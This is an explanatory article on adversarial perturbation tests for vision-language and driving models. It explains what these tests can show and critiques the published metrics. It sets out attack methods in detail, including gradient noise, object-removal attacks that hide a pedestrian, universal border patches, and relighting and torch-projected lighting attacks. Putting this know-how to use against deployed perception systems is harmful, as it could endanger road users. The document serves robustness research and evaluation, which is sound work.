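# Meaning-preserving adversarial perturbations for multimodal models, and what tests at a fixed intensity can show

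## What a meaning-preserving perturbation test is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, it can be given a photograph of a street and asked how many cars are parked there. Researchers mostly judge such models by their accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which does not show how a model reached its answers. In their survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that a model can answer many benchmark questions from the text alone, from a single frame or from static appearance.

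In a perturbation test, the experimenter alters the picture, the video or the wording in a way that should not change the right answer, asks the question again, and records whether the model's answer changes. Some people run such tests to find out how a model will handle fog, a shaking camera or a clumsily phrased request, and others to find out what an attacker could do to it.

The example from here on is a ten-second dashcam clip of a city street. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second. A traffic light ahead turns red, two seconds later a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the clip ends as she enters the car's lane, 25 metres in front of the bumper.

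### How a model takes in a video

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that it converts into lists of numbers. In a VLM, a vision encoder first turns the image into numerical features. A connector then converts those features into lists of the same length as those for text tokens, so that images and words can form one sequence. In their survey, Wu and colleagues write this as z = P(E(x)), where x is the series of frames, E the encoder, P the connector and z the series of visual tokens.

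*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in the Gemma 3 family cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and that averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 tokens. Each token then represents a block of roughly 56 × 56 pixels. If the image has a 90-degree field of view, a person 25 metres away is about 30 pixels tall, so the pedestrian in the example could fit inside a single block.

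Video loses further information because the program samples frames instead of using them all. *TimeLens* (2025) sampled two frames a second in its experiments, merged each consecutive pair, and allowed 3,584 tokens for a whole video. At those settings, the ten-second clip would become ten merged pairs with at most 358 tokens each, and a one-minute clip would become sixty pairs with about 60 each. A flash of glare that lasts a third of a second can fall between two samples and never reach the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that receives the time in seconds as text before each group of frames, so anyone who slows a clip has to decide whether to stretch the written times too. The question goes into the same sequence as the visual tokens, and the language model produces its answer from the whole sequence.

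A vision-language-action model (VLA) has a similar front end but outputs actions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it as a = H(F(x)), where F is a VLM and H, the action head, turns F's internal representation into an action a. In a car, x holds the camera images, an instruction and the vehicle's own speed and steering angle. The action may be a series of points to drive through, or values for steering, throttle and brake. Each action affects what the camera records next, so an early error can grow, or the model can recover from it.

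The action is also what the test has to measure. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave driving VLAs contradictory written rationales (emergency braking, turning, hard acceleration) for the same scene. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had its camera images or the car's recent motion. Scoring only the models' text would not have shown what the car was going to do.

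### Meaning relative to a question

Write x for an input, q for a question and y(x, q) for the correct answer. A perturbation T is meaning-preserving for q when

y(T(x), q) = y(x, q).

This definition depends only on the input, the question and the true answer, not on the model, and it can't be applied until q is fixed. If the crossing clip is played at half speed, the answer to "Is there a pedestrian?" is still yes, but the answer to "Can the car stop in time?" can change. Assume that the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the driver needs one second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 14 metres per second, the car travels 14 metres before braking begins and another 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres before it stops. The total is 28 metres, so the answer is no. In the slowed clip, the car appears to travel at 7 metres per second and needs only 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 metres,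 so the answer is yes.

The workable convention is that the correct answer is the one that follows from the input as given, including whatever the question states about it. One might object that the car was doing 50 km/h however fast the file plays, so the true answer is still no. The objection has some force, since a video is, as the survey by Wu and colleagues puts it, a lossy trace of the world, and different states of the world may leave indistinguishable traces. But even a careful viewer can't be counted on to notice the slowing and correct for it. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by different researchers with the same surnames, found that human experts typically misjudged playback speed by a factor of 1.6, and a video-language model by a factor of 4.8. Slowing a clip by a factor of two is not far outside the human error. A test author who slows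 clips therefore does better to state the playback speed or drop the questions that depend on it.

*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a more general rule, y(Tv) = π(y(v)), where T transforms a video v and π maps the old answer to the new one. For example, a clip of someone closing a rice cooker shows someone opening it when played backwards, so π swaps the two answers. Meaning preservation is the special case in which π leaves the answer unchanged. Reversal, mirroring and slowing are therefore not inherently safe or unsafe, since their effect on the answer can vary.

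Validity therefore depends on both the input and the question. The driving scenes in the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) each come with questions on perception, object relations, motion and driving decisions, and an altered scene could be valid for the perception questions but not for those on motion. A definition based on a text description is looser. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for an input that matches the meaning of a given text but makes the model produce an output conceptually different from that text. The half-speed clip matches "a pedestrian crosses in front of a car", but it is still useless for the question about stopping.

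A meaning-preserving perturbation for a VLA keeps the goal the same. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot arms, requires every change to preserve the task objective and the success criterion. The correct movements may still differ. For example, if someone moves the soup tin, the arm has to reach somewhere else to put the same tin in the same basket.

Finally, an unchanged answer is weak evidence of understanding. Kim and colleagues tested a VLM trained in the usual way, on captions and questions, on 540 items about changes of speed within a clip. A simple classifier could read the answer from the vision encoder's features 87% of the time, but the VLM itself scored 33.7%, where guessing gives 33.3%. It gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed counterpart in 89% of cases. On a question for which re-timing preserves meaning, this would look like robustness. Likewise,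 some robot policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* carried out their usual grasp after the experimenters had removed the target object. A meaning-preserving test therefore needs companion items on which the right answer does change, because without them a model that ignores the input would get a perfect score.

### Three things that "changing the dynamics" can mean

Attacking or shifting the dynamics of a scene means different things in different papers on video robustness. The survey by Wu and colleagues distinguishes the world, whose state changes over time, from the video a camera takes of it and the internal state a model computes from that video. An experimenter can interfere with any of the three.

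A perturbation can change a model's internal state while leaving the events in a video unchanged. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack on driving videos that changes pixels in moving regions so that an encoder's features for neighbouring frames no longer resemble each other. The clip looks the same or nearly the same to a human viewer, but the altered pixels lead the model to compute a different motion. The intended error is for the model to infer that a pedestrian crossed after a vehicle stopped, when she crossed before it stopped.

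Altering the video changes how the clip shows the street, but not what happens there. For example, the camera may shake, the exposure may drift, frames may go missing or playback may slow down. Altering the world changes what the objects do, so the pedestrian might set off a second earlier, hesitate or run. To produce these changes, the experimenter needs a simulator, a video generator or another day of filming.

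The table applies one or two changes of each kind to the crossing clip, for which the original answers are yes, yes and no.

| Change to the clip | Is there a pedestrian? | Does the light turn red before she sets off? | Can the car stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise too faint for a viewer to notice | yes | yes | no |
| Playback at half speed | yes | yes | changes to yes |
| Frames in reverse order | yes | changes to no | no longer makes sense |
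| Pedestrian sets off one second earlier | yes | yes | changes to yes |

In the last row, the car can stop because it is 14 metres further back when the pedestrian enters its lane, which leaves it a sufficient 39 metres. Faint noise preserves every answer in the table, since a viewer sees the same clip. Changing the pedestrian's movement may change the answers, so someone has to work out the new answer to each question. A model that says the car can now stop is therefore wrong if the clip only has added pixel noise, but right if the pedestrian started earlier.

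### Searching for failures or applying a fixed rule

A corruption applies a fixed rule, such as adding fog of a given density, to every item, and the test measures the model's average error rate under that rule. To find an adversarial perturbation, the experimenter searches a set of allowed changes to each item for one that makes the model fail. The test then measures the share of items for which such a change exists. The same visual effect can be used in either test. Fog at one density across all clips is a corruption, but it becomes an attack if an algorithm tunes its density and position until the model overlooks the pedestrian.

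Let fail(x′) be 1 if the model errs on x′ and 0 otherwise. The corruption test estimates the mean of fail(T(x)) over items x for one fixed rule T. The adversarial test tries to estimate the mean over x of the maximum of fail(T(x)) over all allowed T. If the fixed rule is in the allowed set, this worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the rate under that rule. A real search may miss a change that causes a failure, so the rate it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but gives little information about how often users will encounter it. A failed attack does not prove that no allowed change would cause a failure.

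A good result on one type of test does not show that a model will do well on another. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 video models separately on unfamiliar or noisy videos, on disrupted frame order and on optimised attacks. MiniCPM-V-2.6-7B came first under attack, 19th on unfamiliar and noisy videos and 22nd on frame order. LLaVA-Video-7B came third on unfamiliar and noisy videos and 22nd under attack. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores were, but reversals this large suggest that robustness is not a single underlying quality.

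How well a search works depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the model towards error. With black-box access, the parameters are hidden, but the attacker may still be able to send inputs and learn from the outputs. The attacker may also build the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that it works on the target too. In the strict version of black-box access that Hu, Wang and colleagues adopt, the algorithm knows neither the target model nor the exact set of inputs that carry the intended meaning.

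When an attack is built on one model and tested on another, a low success rate may reflect poor transfer rather than a robust target. Bin Jahlan and colleagues built their perturbations on two surrogate models and applied them to three others. On 800 driving videos, adding the motion stage to a single-frame attack raised the success rate against Video-LLaVA from 32.6% to 71%. Against Dolphins, a model specialised in driving, the rate barely changed, from 46.9% to 46.2%. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that specialised training may confer some resilience, but surrogates that resemble Dolphins too little would produce the same numbers. Only a white-box attack on Dolphins could distinguish between these explanations.

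### The four choices in every test

The designer of such a test must choose the kind of change, the validity check, the intensity and the measure of failure. Two of the works already introduced make very different choices.

| Choice | Bin Jahlan and colleagues | *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | pixels inside detected objects and moving regions | 42 kinds of change to scene, camera, robot, execution and wording |
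| Validity check | a score of visual similarity between original and altered frames | six rounds of human review of 1,648 altered tasks |
| Intensity | a cap on the change to any pixel: 32, then 16, of 255 brightness steps | parameters set for each kind of change |
| Measure of failure | share of videos whose description changes markedly | drop in the share of tasks completed |

The validity check is meant to catch altered items whose right answer has changed. Without it, the test would count correct replies to those items as failures. Tests usually use a single intensity, so they give only one point on the response curve, which relates performance to intensity.

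Attack success rates deserve more scrutiny than they get, because they depend heavily on how each study defines failure. The rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model fails. Bin Jahlan and colleagues count a success when the model's descriptions before and after the attack have a word overlap below 0.5, meaning that the shared words make up less than half of all the distinct words in the two. Under that rule, "a pedestrian crosses the road" and "someone walks over the street" overlap by 1/9, so the attack succeeds even though the meaning hasn't changed. "The pedestrian crosses before the car stops" and the same sentence with "after" overlap by 5/7, so the attack fails even though the model has confused the order of events, which is the kind of error that motivates the paper. The rule also doesn't measure whether either description is correct. In one printed example that counts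 as a success, the reference caption has the vehicle waiting in traffic. Before the attack, the model described a car moving forward and then stopping, and afterward it described a car driving forward.

A drop in accuracy or task success takes correctness into account, but it is hard to compare between models with different starting scores. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes made while the robot was working lowered the success rate of the policy OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 64.6% and that of the older OpenVLA from 64.6% to 36.4%. OpenVLA-OFT lost more in percentage points (32.5 against 28.2), but OpenVLA lost a larger share of its original success rate (44% against a third). The drop becomes meaningless when a model scores zero to begin with. *Time Blindness* (2025) describes videos whose content shows only in how the frames change over time. Human accuracy on them fell as the frame rate went down,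 while four VLMs of that period scored 0% at every rate from 1 to 30 frames a second. The models' accuracy didn't drop, but only because they couldn't do the task at any frame rate tested.

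## Small pixel changes to images and video

Faint pixel noise was the only change to the crossing clip that didn't affect any of the three answers. We need to explain why a model's answer would change when a viewer can't see the difference.

### The constrained problem

Let x hold the colour values of an image, three for each pixel, and let δ hold the amount added to each value. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired error, and tries to

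minimise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The budget ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. At ε = 8/255, a value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Such small changes can work because they add up over many values. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss L with respect to value i. For small changes, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ. The best choice within the budget is therefore δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ), which moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. The total drop is ε Σ|gᵢ|, and an 896 × 896 pixel image has 2.4 million values contributing to it. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, leaving a net change of about ε√(Σgᵢ²). If all the slopes were the same size, optimised noise would move the loss about 1,550 times as far as equally faint random noise. The true ratio is smaller because real slopes are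 unequal and the approximation soon breaks down, but this gap is why a model can be steady under random noise and still fail under an attack.

The slopes change as the image changes, so the attacker usually takes many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε),

where ∇L is the list of slopes at the current altered image and α is the step size. In words: compute the loss, work out for each value whether raising or lowering it would reduce that loss, move the value by α in that direction, and pull back any change that exceeds the budget. The pulling back is the projection. A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with α = ε. After K steps no value can have moved by more than Kα, so a generous budget goes partly unused if the steps are too few or too short.

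### Aiming at the text or at the features

An attacker can define the loss L on the text the model writes or on the model's internal features. For text, L can be the log-probability of the correct answer, which the attack minimises. For features, L compares the encoder's output E(x + δ) with its output for either the original image or a target image the attacker has chosen. Minimising −‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² moves the features away from the original's, and minimising ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖² moves them towards the target's.

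A text loss depends on a particular question, so noise that makes a model answer that there is no pedestrian may not affect its answer about the traffic light. The attacker also has to backpropagate through the whole language model to compute the gradients. A feature loss needs only the encoder and no question, but it gives the attacker less control over what the model writes.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the encoder in four open VLMs, where it holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. They ran two 50-step attacks on each of 1,000 photographs, one away from the original and one towards another photograph chosen at random. A small language model then judged the VLMs' one-sentence descriptions. The attack budgets are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.05 allows a change of about 13 brightness levels out of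 255, and 0.20 allows 51.

| Model | Describes the chosen image, ε = 0.05 | Describes the chosen image, ε = 0.20 | No longer describes the original, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Making a model describe a photograph wrongly is clearly much easier than making it give a description the attacker chose. The first two columns contain few false successes, because a harmless rewording will almost never happen to describe a randomly chosen other photograph. The number of false successes in the last column depends on how often the judge would call two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph different.

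Phi's 2% may be a sign of robustness, as Zini and colleagues conclude. However, encoders expose their features at different layers, so the attack had to be adapted to each model, and matching features at a layer with little influence on the text would also produce a low figure.

*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two aims in one loss, with a text term, an encoder-feature term and a third term for the features of an image classifier trained to resist attacks. It also replaces the PGD loop with a generator, a network trained once to produce noise for any frame in a single pass. In one example, the attacked model called a Mercedes-Benz a Fiat but still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly, which it could do from general knowledge without the video. As with re-timed clips, a correct answer under attack may only mean that the model didn't need the visual input.

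### Which frames the noise reaches

At 30 frames a second, the crossing clip has 300 frames, and a model that samples two a second reads 20 of them. If an attacker alters one frame at random, the model has a 1 in 15 chance of reading it. If the attacker alters 60 random frames, the model reads four of them on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that models also choose frames differently (at even intervals, at scene changes, or by a learned measure of importance), so noise added to the frames one model reads can miss the frames another reads. Their generator therefore alters every frame.

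Pooling weakens the noise further. Suppose a model averages the features of m frames. An attack that shifts one frame's features by a distance d moves the average by only d/m. Shifting the features of all m frames by d moves the average by about d/√m if the directions are unrelated, and by the full d only if the directions are all the same.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *VIDDoS* that frame sampling and pooling dilute noise spread thinly over the picture, so they instead replace the pixels in a small patch at the same place in every frame. The arithmetic supports their argument for noise computed separately for each frame. But video models may still be vulnerable to faint noise, because an attacker who computes gradients through the pooling step can align the shifts across frames.

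*CAVALRY-V* tested seven video models on a question-answering benchmark, adding noise of at most 16/255 to every frame. The noise, built using a small surrogate model, lowered their scores by between 6% and 14%. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, fell from 1.88 to 1.70. The paper's headline figure, a 22.8% average improvement, compares these drops with those from the best earlier attack. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the new attack lowered the score by 0.18 and the earlier one by 0.17.

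Many video attacks also confine the noise to part of each frame, such as detected objects or moving regions. This keeps the rest of the picture clean, but fewer values then contribute to the sum ε Σ|gᵢ| in the formula above.

### The Spatial Temporal Coherence Attack

Bin Jahlan and colleagues' Spatial Temporal Coherence Attack (STCA) is a three-stage attack on driving videos that combines frame selection, masks and a loss on consecutive frames.

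In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA write captions for each video, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, selects the best three. This stage changes no pixels. In the object stage, CLIP picks the 60 frames that best fit those captions, and a detector draws boxes around the objects in them. PGD then alters the pixels inside the boxes until a surrogate model called TCL no longer matches the frames to the captions.

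The motion stage alters the already altered video again, using the video encoder LanguageBind as surrogate. It is meant to lower both terms of its loss, which measure the match between video and captions and the average similarity between the features of consecutive frames. (The paper describes maximising the caption term, which as printed would have the opposite effect, so this is probably a slip.) The stage adds noise only where the detector's boxes differ from one frame to the next.

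That mask shows motion only roughly. When a pedestrian's box slides a few pixels sideways, the difference covers two thin strips at the box's edges, not the pedestrian. The boxes around parked cars also shift because the camera is moving.

The table shows the success rates, with FGSM and ordinary PGD on the TCL surrogate for comparison. The first four columns of results cover 800 videos from the driving dataset BDD100K, and the last two cover 85 twenty-second scenes from nuScenes, another driving dataset.

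| Target | FGSM | PGD | Object stage | Both stages | Object stage, nuScenes | Both stages, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 25.2% | 47.2% | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4% | 44.8% | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 18.1% | 36.2% | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the rise from 32.6% to 71% on Video-LLaVA to the disruption of coherence over time. The experiment can't show that, because the motion stage also adds noise and introduces a second surrogate. The object stage has a nominal limit of 32/255, but its twenty steps of 1/255 can reach only 20/255, and the motion stage can then add up to another 16/255. Structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, falls from 0.93 to 0.82. The second surrogate is also close to Video-LLaVA's own visual encoders, which come from LanguageBind. A fair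 comparison would add the same extra noise, using the same surrogate, without the term for consecutive frames.

Even then, the term itself is not specific to time. Damaging each frame separately would also make neighbouring frames less alike in their features.

The starting point of 32.6% is also low, since ordinary PGD reached 47.2% on the same model. The object masks seem to have weakened the attack there, and the gain over the better baseline is 24 points instead of 38. On Dolphins, the rise on nuScenes is eight scenes out of 85.

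### Testing the measure of success

All these rates depend on the word-overlap rule, whose threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds. If two descriptions have n distinct words each and share s of them, the overlap is s/(2n − s), which reaches 0.5 only when s is at least two thirds of n. Two descriptions with thirty distinct words each must therefore share at least twenty to count as unchanged.

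The paper's first stage is supposed to produce captions that are equivalent in meaning, and one printed example gives three for a single video. The first caption describes dashboard footage of a tree-lined street on a clear day, and the second describes a car driving through a sunny urban neighbourhood. These two share only one of their 23 distinct words, "a", so their overlap is 0.04. The other two pairs score about 0.08. If a model had given one of these captions before the attack and another after it, the rule would have counted the attack as a success.

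This example is harsher than the experiment because the experiment compares a model with itself, and a model tends to repeat its own phrasing. The researchers did not run a control to measure how much it does so. They could have had each model describe each clean video twice, or added random noise of the same strength, and counted how often the overlap fell below 0.5. Instead, they queried each model once on the original video and once on the attacked one. They used the same prompt both times, which rules out the prompt as a cause of the difference but not ordinary variation in wording.

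The FGSM column roughly indicates how large that variation can be. If harmless noise had pushed Video-LLaVA past the threshold on much more than a quarter of the videos, FGSM would presumably have scored above 25.2%, assuming a similar perturbation budget. So a good part of the 71% probably reflects an effect of the attack on the descriptions, though not necessarily errors in them.

### Noise that follows the motion

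*CAVALRY-V* comes with a measure of whether the noise itself moves with the scene. Take the noise on one frame, shift it the way the video's content moves, and compare it with the noise on the next frame:

NFC = 1 − ‖W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ‖ / ‖δₜ‖,

where W is the shift and NFC stands for normalised flow consistency. If the noise on the pedestrian's coat travels with the coat, the two patterns match and the score is 1. Zhang and colleagues report 0.84 for their own attack, −0.53 for uniform random noise, and −4.07 and −5.99 for two earlier attacks.

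They read negative scores as noise that moves against the content of the video, but the formula doesn't support this. Two unrelated patterns of equal size differ by √2 times that size, so fresh random noise on every frame should score about 1 − √2 = −0.41, not far from the reported −0.53. Even a pattern that reversed its sign on every frame would score only −1. For a score of −4.07, the noise on one frame must be at least four times as strong as the noise on the next. The very low scores must therefore come at least partly from changes in the noise's strength between frames.

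It is also unclear whether following the motion in a video makes an attack better at confusing models about time. On the benchmark's temporal reasoning questions, *CAVALRY-V*, which follows the motion, lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 1.63 to 1.33, the largest drop of any attack tested on that model. But it left MiniCPM-o-2.6 at 1.55, while X-Transfer, which puts one fixed pattern on every frame, lowered that model's score to 1.50. X-Transfer also lowered InternVL2.5-8B's score more, from 1.38 to 1.24, compared with 1.30 under *CAVALRY-V*.

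### Changing one object and keeping the rest

An attack that scrambles the whole scene can be too strong for its purpose, because a car could treat the model's output as an error. In one example from *ADVEDM* (2025), a driving model under an ordinary attack reported a plate of fruit and a cat, and concluded that no driving decision was possible. The attack in *ADVEDM* instead makes the model miss one object, or see one that isn't there, while still reading everything else correctly. In the crossing clip, the model would still report the traffic light and the road but not the pedestrian.

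To remove an object, the attack first finds the fifth of the image patches whose features best match the object's name. Its loss then has three terms. One moves the features of the whole image away from the name, another makes the selected patches look to the encoder as if they were blank, and the last holds the features of all other patches where they were. Adding an object works in a similar way, with a picture of the new object as the model for a patch of background. The budget is 8/255. (The printed constraint limits the total size of the change, but a total of 8/255 over a whole image would be almost nothing, so it is presumably a cap per value.)

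On 1,000 ordinary photographs, the removal attack succeeded in 76.8% of cases, averaged over five models, and 66.7% of the objects in the original description remained. Ordinary PGD succeeded about as often, at 73.9%, but only 19.2% of the objects remained. The third term of the loss accounts for much of this difference, since without it the share that remained fell to about 35%. A third of the objects still disappeared with the full loss, though some of those would probably also be missing from a second description of the clean photograph.

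On driving images the gap with PGD appears much larger, 74.5% against 17.3% on one dataset, but an attack counts as successful there when the model makes the decision that would be right if the object were absent. PGD doesn't aim for that, so its low success rate is little evidence of how well the models withstand it.

STCA left open whether Dolphins resists attack because it was trained on driving or only because the surrogates were a poor match. *ADVEDM* computes its noise on the target's own encoder, which is easy to obtain because driving systems often use a public one unchanged. Its removal attack succeeded on 84% of images against Dolphins, compared with 62% to 78% against three general models. On a second dataset, it succeeded on 86% against Dolphins and 75% to 83% against the general models. *ADVEDM* tested single images, 100 per dataset, and used a different measure from STCA, but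 its results make poor transfer the likelier explanation.

### One perturbation, different outputs

The attacks described so far all tailor the noise to the input. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many inputs, usually by pushing them all towards the same error. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one whose effect depends on what the picture shows, so that the same pattern might produce "accelerate" for one kind of scene and "merge" for another.

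The pattern is confined to a border six pixels wide or a small square in each corner, and inside that area the pixels can take any value instead of staying within an ε bound. It covers little of the scene, so the correct answers to most questions stay the same, but a viewer would notice it. Since the border is the same in every frame, a model that samples only some of the frames still receives it.

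The mechanism follows from the same kind of approximation as before, taken around the pattern this time:

E(x + δ) ≈ E(δ) + J x,

where J holds the slopes of the encoder's features at δ. The first term is the same for every image and moves all of them to a distant region of feature space. The second depends on the image and spreads them out within that region, and the optimisation tries to line up each kind of scene with its assigned output. Li and colleagues checked the first part by giving a model the pattern on a black image, whose features did lie in the middle of those of the altered photographs. The formula also implies a limit. The encoder can stretch the distance between two images only so far, so the more alike two scenes are, the harder it is to send them to different outputs.

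An attack counted as a success only if the model produced the assigned words exactly and in order, so a harmless rewording could not count. On Qwen2.5-VL, the border succeeded on 93% of test images with two outputs, 66% with five and 31% with nine. On driving footage with five outputs, the success rate averaged 62% across three models. Those test images are not fully independent, because each kind of scene consists of ten similar frames from one video, half used to build the pattern and half to test it. On InternVL3, the attack's success rate was 100% on the first half and 61% on the second, so much of the effect was lost even between near-identical frames.

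## Changes of light, viewpoint and wording

A large perturbation can leave the correct answer unchanged. If the sun comes out during the crossing clip, nearly every pixel changes by far more than 8/255, but the light still turns red before the pedestrian sets off, and the car still can't stop in time.

### From pixels to a few parameters

The attacks in the previous section searched over millions of pixel values. An attack on appearance searches over a short list of parameters θ, such as the positions of three lamps, and leaves the pixels to a program G that turns the parameters into a picture:

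maximise L(G(x, θ)) over the allowed θ,

where L now measures the model's error. A pixel attack gains its strength by adding up millions of tiny effects. A search over a dozen parameters can't do that, so it has to find large changes that happen to confuse the model.

The guarantee that meaning is preserved is weaker, however, than with a small ε, where a viewer sees the same picture whatever the attack does. It holds only if G produces a valid picture for every allowed θ, which depends on how G works.

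Researchers developed this idea on image classifiers, roughly between 2018 and 2020. Hu and colleagues trace it to "unrestricted" adversarial examples, in which a generative model produced the images and human judgement replaced the pixel limit. Later attacks searched the internal parameters of such generators. Other attacks used light. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on face recognition that projected patterns onto faces. Researchers later used lasers, shadows and reflections, often on traffic signs.

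### The Illumination Transformation Attack

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, apply the idea to VLMs. Their Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) places three lamps in a photograph and describes each by its position (xᵢ, yᵢ), brightness Iᵢ and radius rᵢ. The light at a point z is

F(z) = Σ Iᵢ exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²),

that is, three soft spots that fade with distance. Twelve numbers fix the whole arrangement. IC-Light, a relighting model, then redraws the photograph as it might look under that light. It is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise over many small steps.

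Computing slopes back through those steps is impractical, so the attack uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It draws 20 lamp arrangements from a bell-shaped distribution, relights the photograph with each, and scores the results. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best arrangements, adjusts its spread to match, and draws again. Over 200 rounds, the attack can relight one photograph 4,000 times.

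The score has three terms. The main one is −log p, where p is the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label out of 80. The target is a version of CLIP, the image-text matching model. A second term, LPIPS, compares the original and relit photographs through the features of another network and penalises visible differences. The last one penalises lamps that sit too close together, since three lamps in one place would amount to a single lamp. (The printed formula gives all three terms a plus sign, although the attack needs the first to be high and the other two low.)

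Liu and colleagues call the relighting physics-based, but its light sources have no depth and the method doesn't compute where shadows should fall. It relies on IC-Light's training to preserve meaning, with LPIPS as a secondary safeguard, and both can fail on small details. If the relighting washed out the red light in the crossing clip, the question about the traffic light could no longer be answered, but the LPIPS score would barely change because it compares whole pictures.

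The experiments used 300 photographs of everyday objects. To test captioning and question answering, Liu and colleagues reused images made to fool the CLIP encoder in each VLM, and GPT-4 graded the replies.

| Model and task | Original | Random lighting | Optimised lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming the object | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14, naming the object | 98% | 81% | 64% |
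| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, naming the object | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, naming the object | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 78.6% | 69.0% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6, captions | 72.1% | 69.2% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 68% | 59% | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6, questions | 64% | 50% | 43% |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 45% | 40% | 19% |
| InstructBLIP, questions | 68% | 57% | 44% |

The random-lighting column is the most useful part of this experiment, and many attack papers have no such comparison. For the four CLIP models, random lamps caused between 36% and 62% of the drop in performance that optimised lamps caused. Across all six VLMs that answered questions, random lighting lowered the score by 9.5 points on average and optimised lighting by 22.8. Optimising the lighting clearly adds to the damage, but random lighting alone causes a good part of it.

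It may not even need a change of light, because every relit photograph has passed through IC-Light, which can alter textures and edges as it redraws them. Relighting each photograph to match its original illumination would have measured these alterations separately. GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, on a four-point scale, suggest that they are considerable. The originals scored 3.65, the randomly lit versions between 2.24 and 2.56, and the optimised ones about 2.15, so most of the loss in naturalness came with relighting of any kind. The random lighting doesn't depend on the model under attack, so the spread of about 0.3 among its scores also indicates how noisy the ratings are.

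### A lighting attack with a torch

Using real light removes the need to trust a relighting model. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, designed an attack that casts a coloured triangle onto the scene with only a torch, a sheet of coloured plastic and a paper cutout.

Nine numbers describe the triangle: the centre and radius of a circle, three angles that place the corners on that circle, and three colour values. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 random triangles, keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right label, mixes their numbers, changes a few at random and repeats. It stops when the model's top prediction is wrong or after 200 generations.

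Zhao and colleagues first tested the attack digitally, on the same 300 photographs as ITA. The circle's radius was at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side. A triangle inside a circle of radius r has an area of at most (3√3/4)r², so it covered at most 5.2% of a square picture. Accuracy still fell to 29% for OpenCLIP, 23% for Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 11% for OpenAI CLIP. In question answering, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 68% to 24% and OpenFlamingo from 45% to 3%.

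These drops are much larger than ITA's, but the comparison has no column for random triangles, so it's unknown how much of each drop comes from the search. The digital triangle also doesn't behave quite like light from a torch, which can only brighten a scene. The program mixes the original pixel and the triangle's colour equally, so a dark triangle darkens what lies beneath it.

For the physical trials, Zhao and colleagues filmed everyday objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. They optimised a triangle on frames from that video, starting from colours they had measured by filming the plastic sheets with the same camera. They then measured the angles with a protractor, cut out the shape, projected it onto the chosen spot and filmed again. For classification, they measured the share of frames in the second video that the model got wrong.

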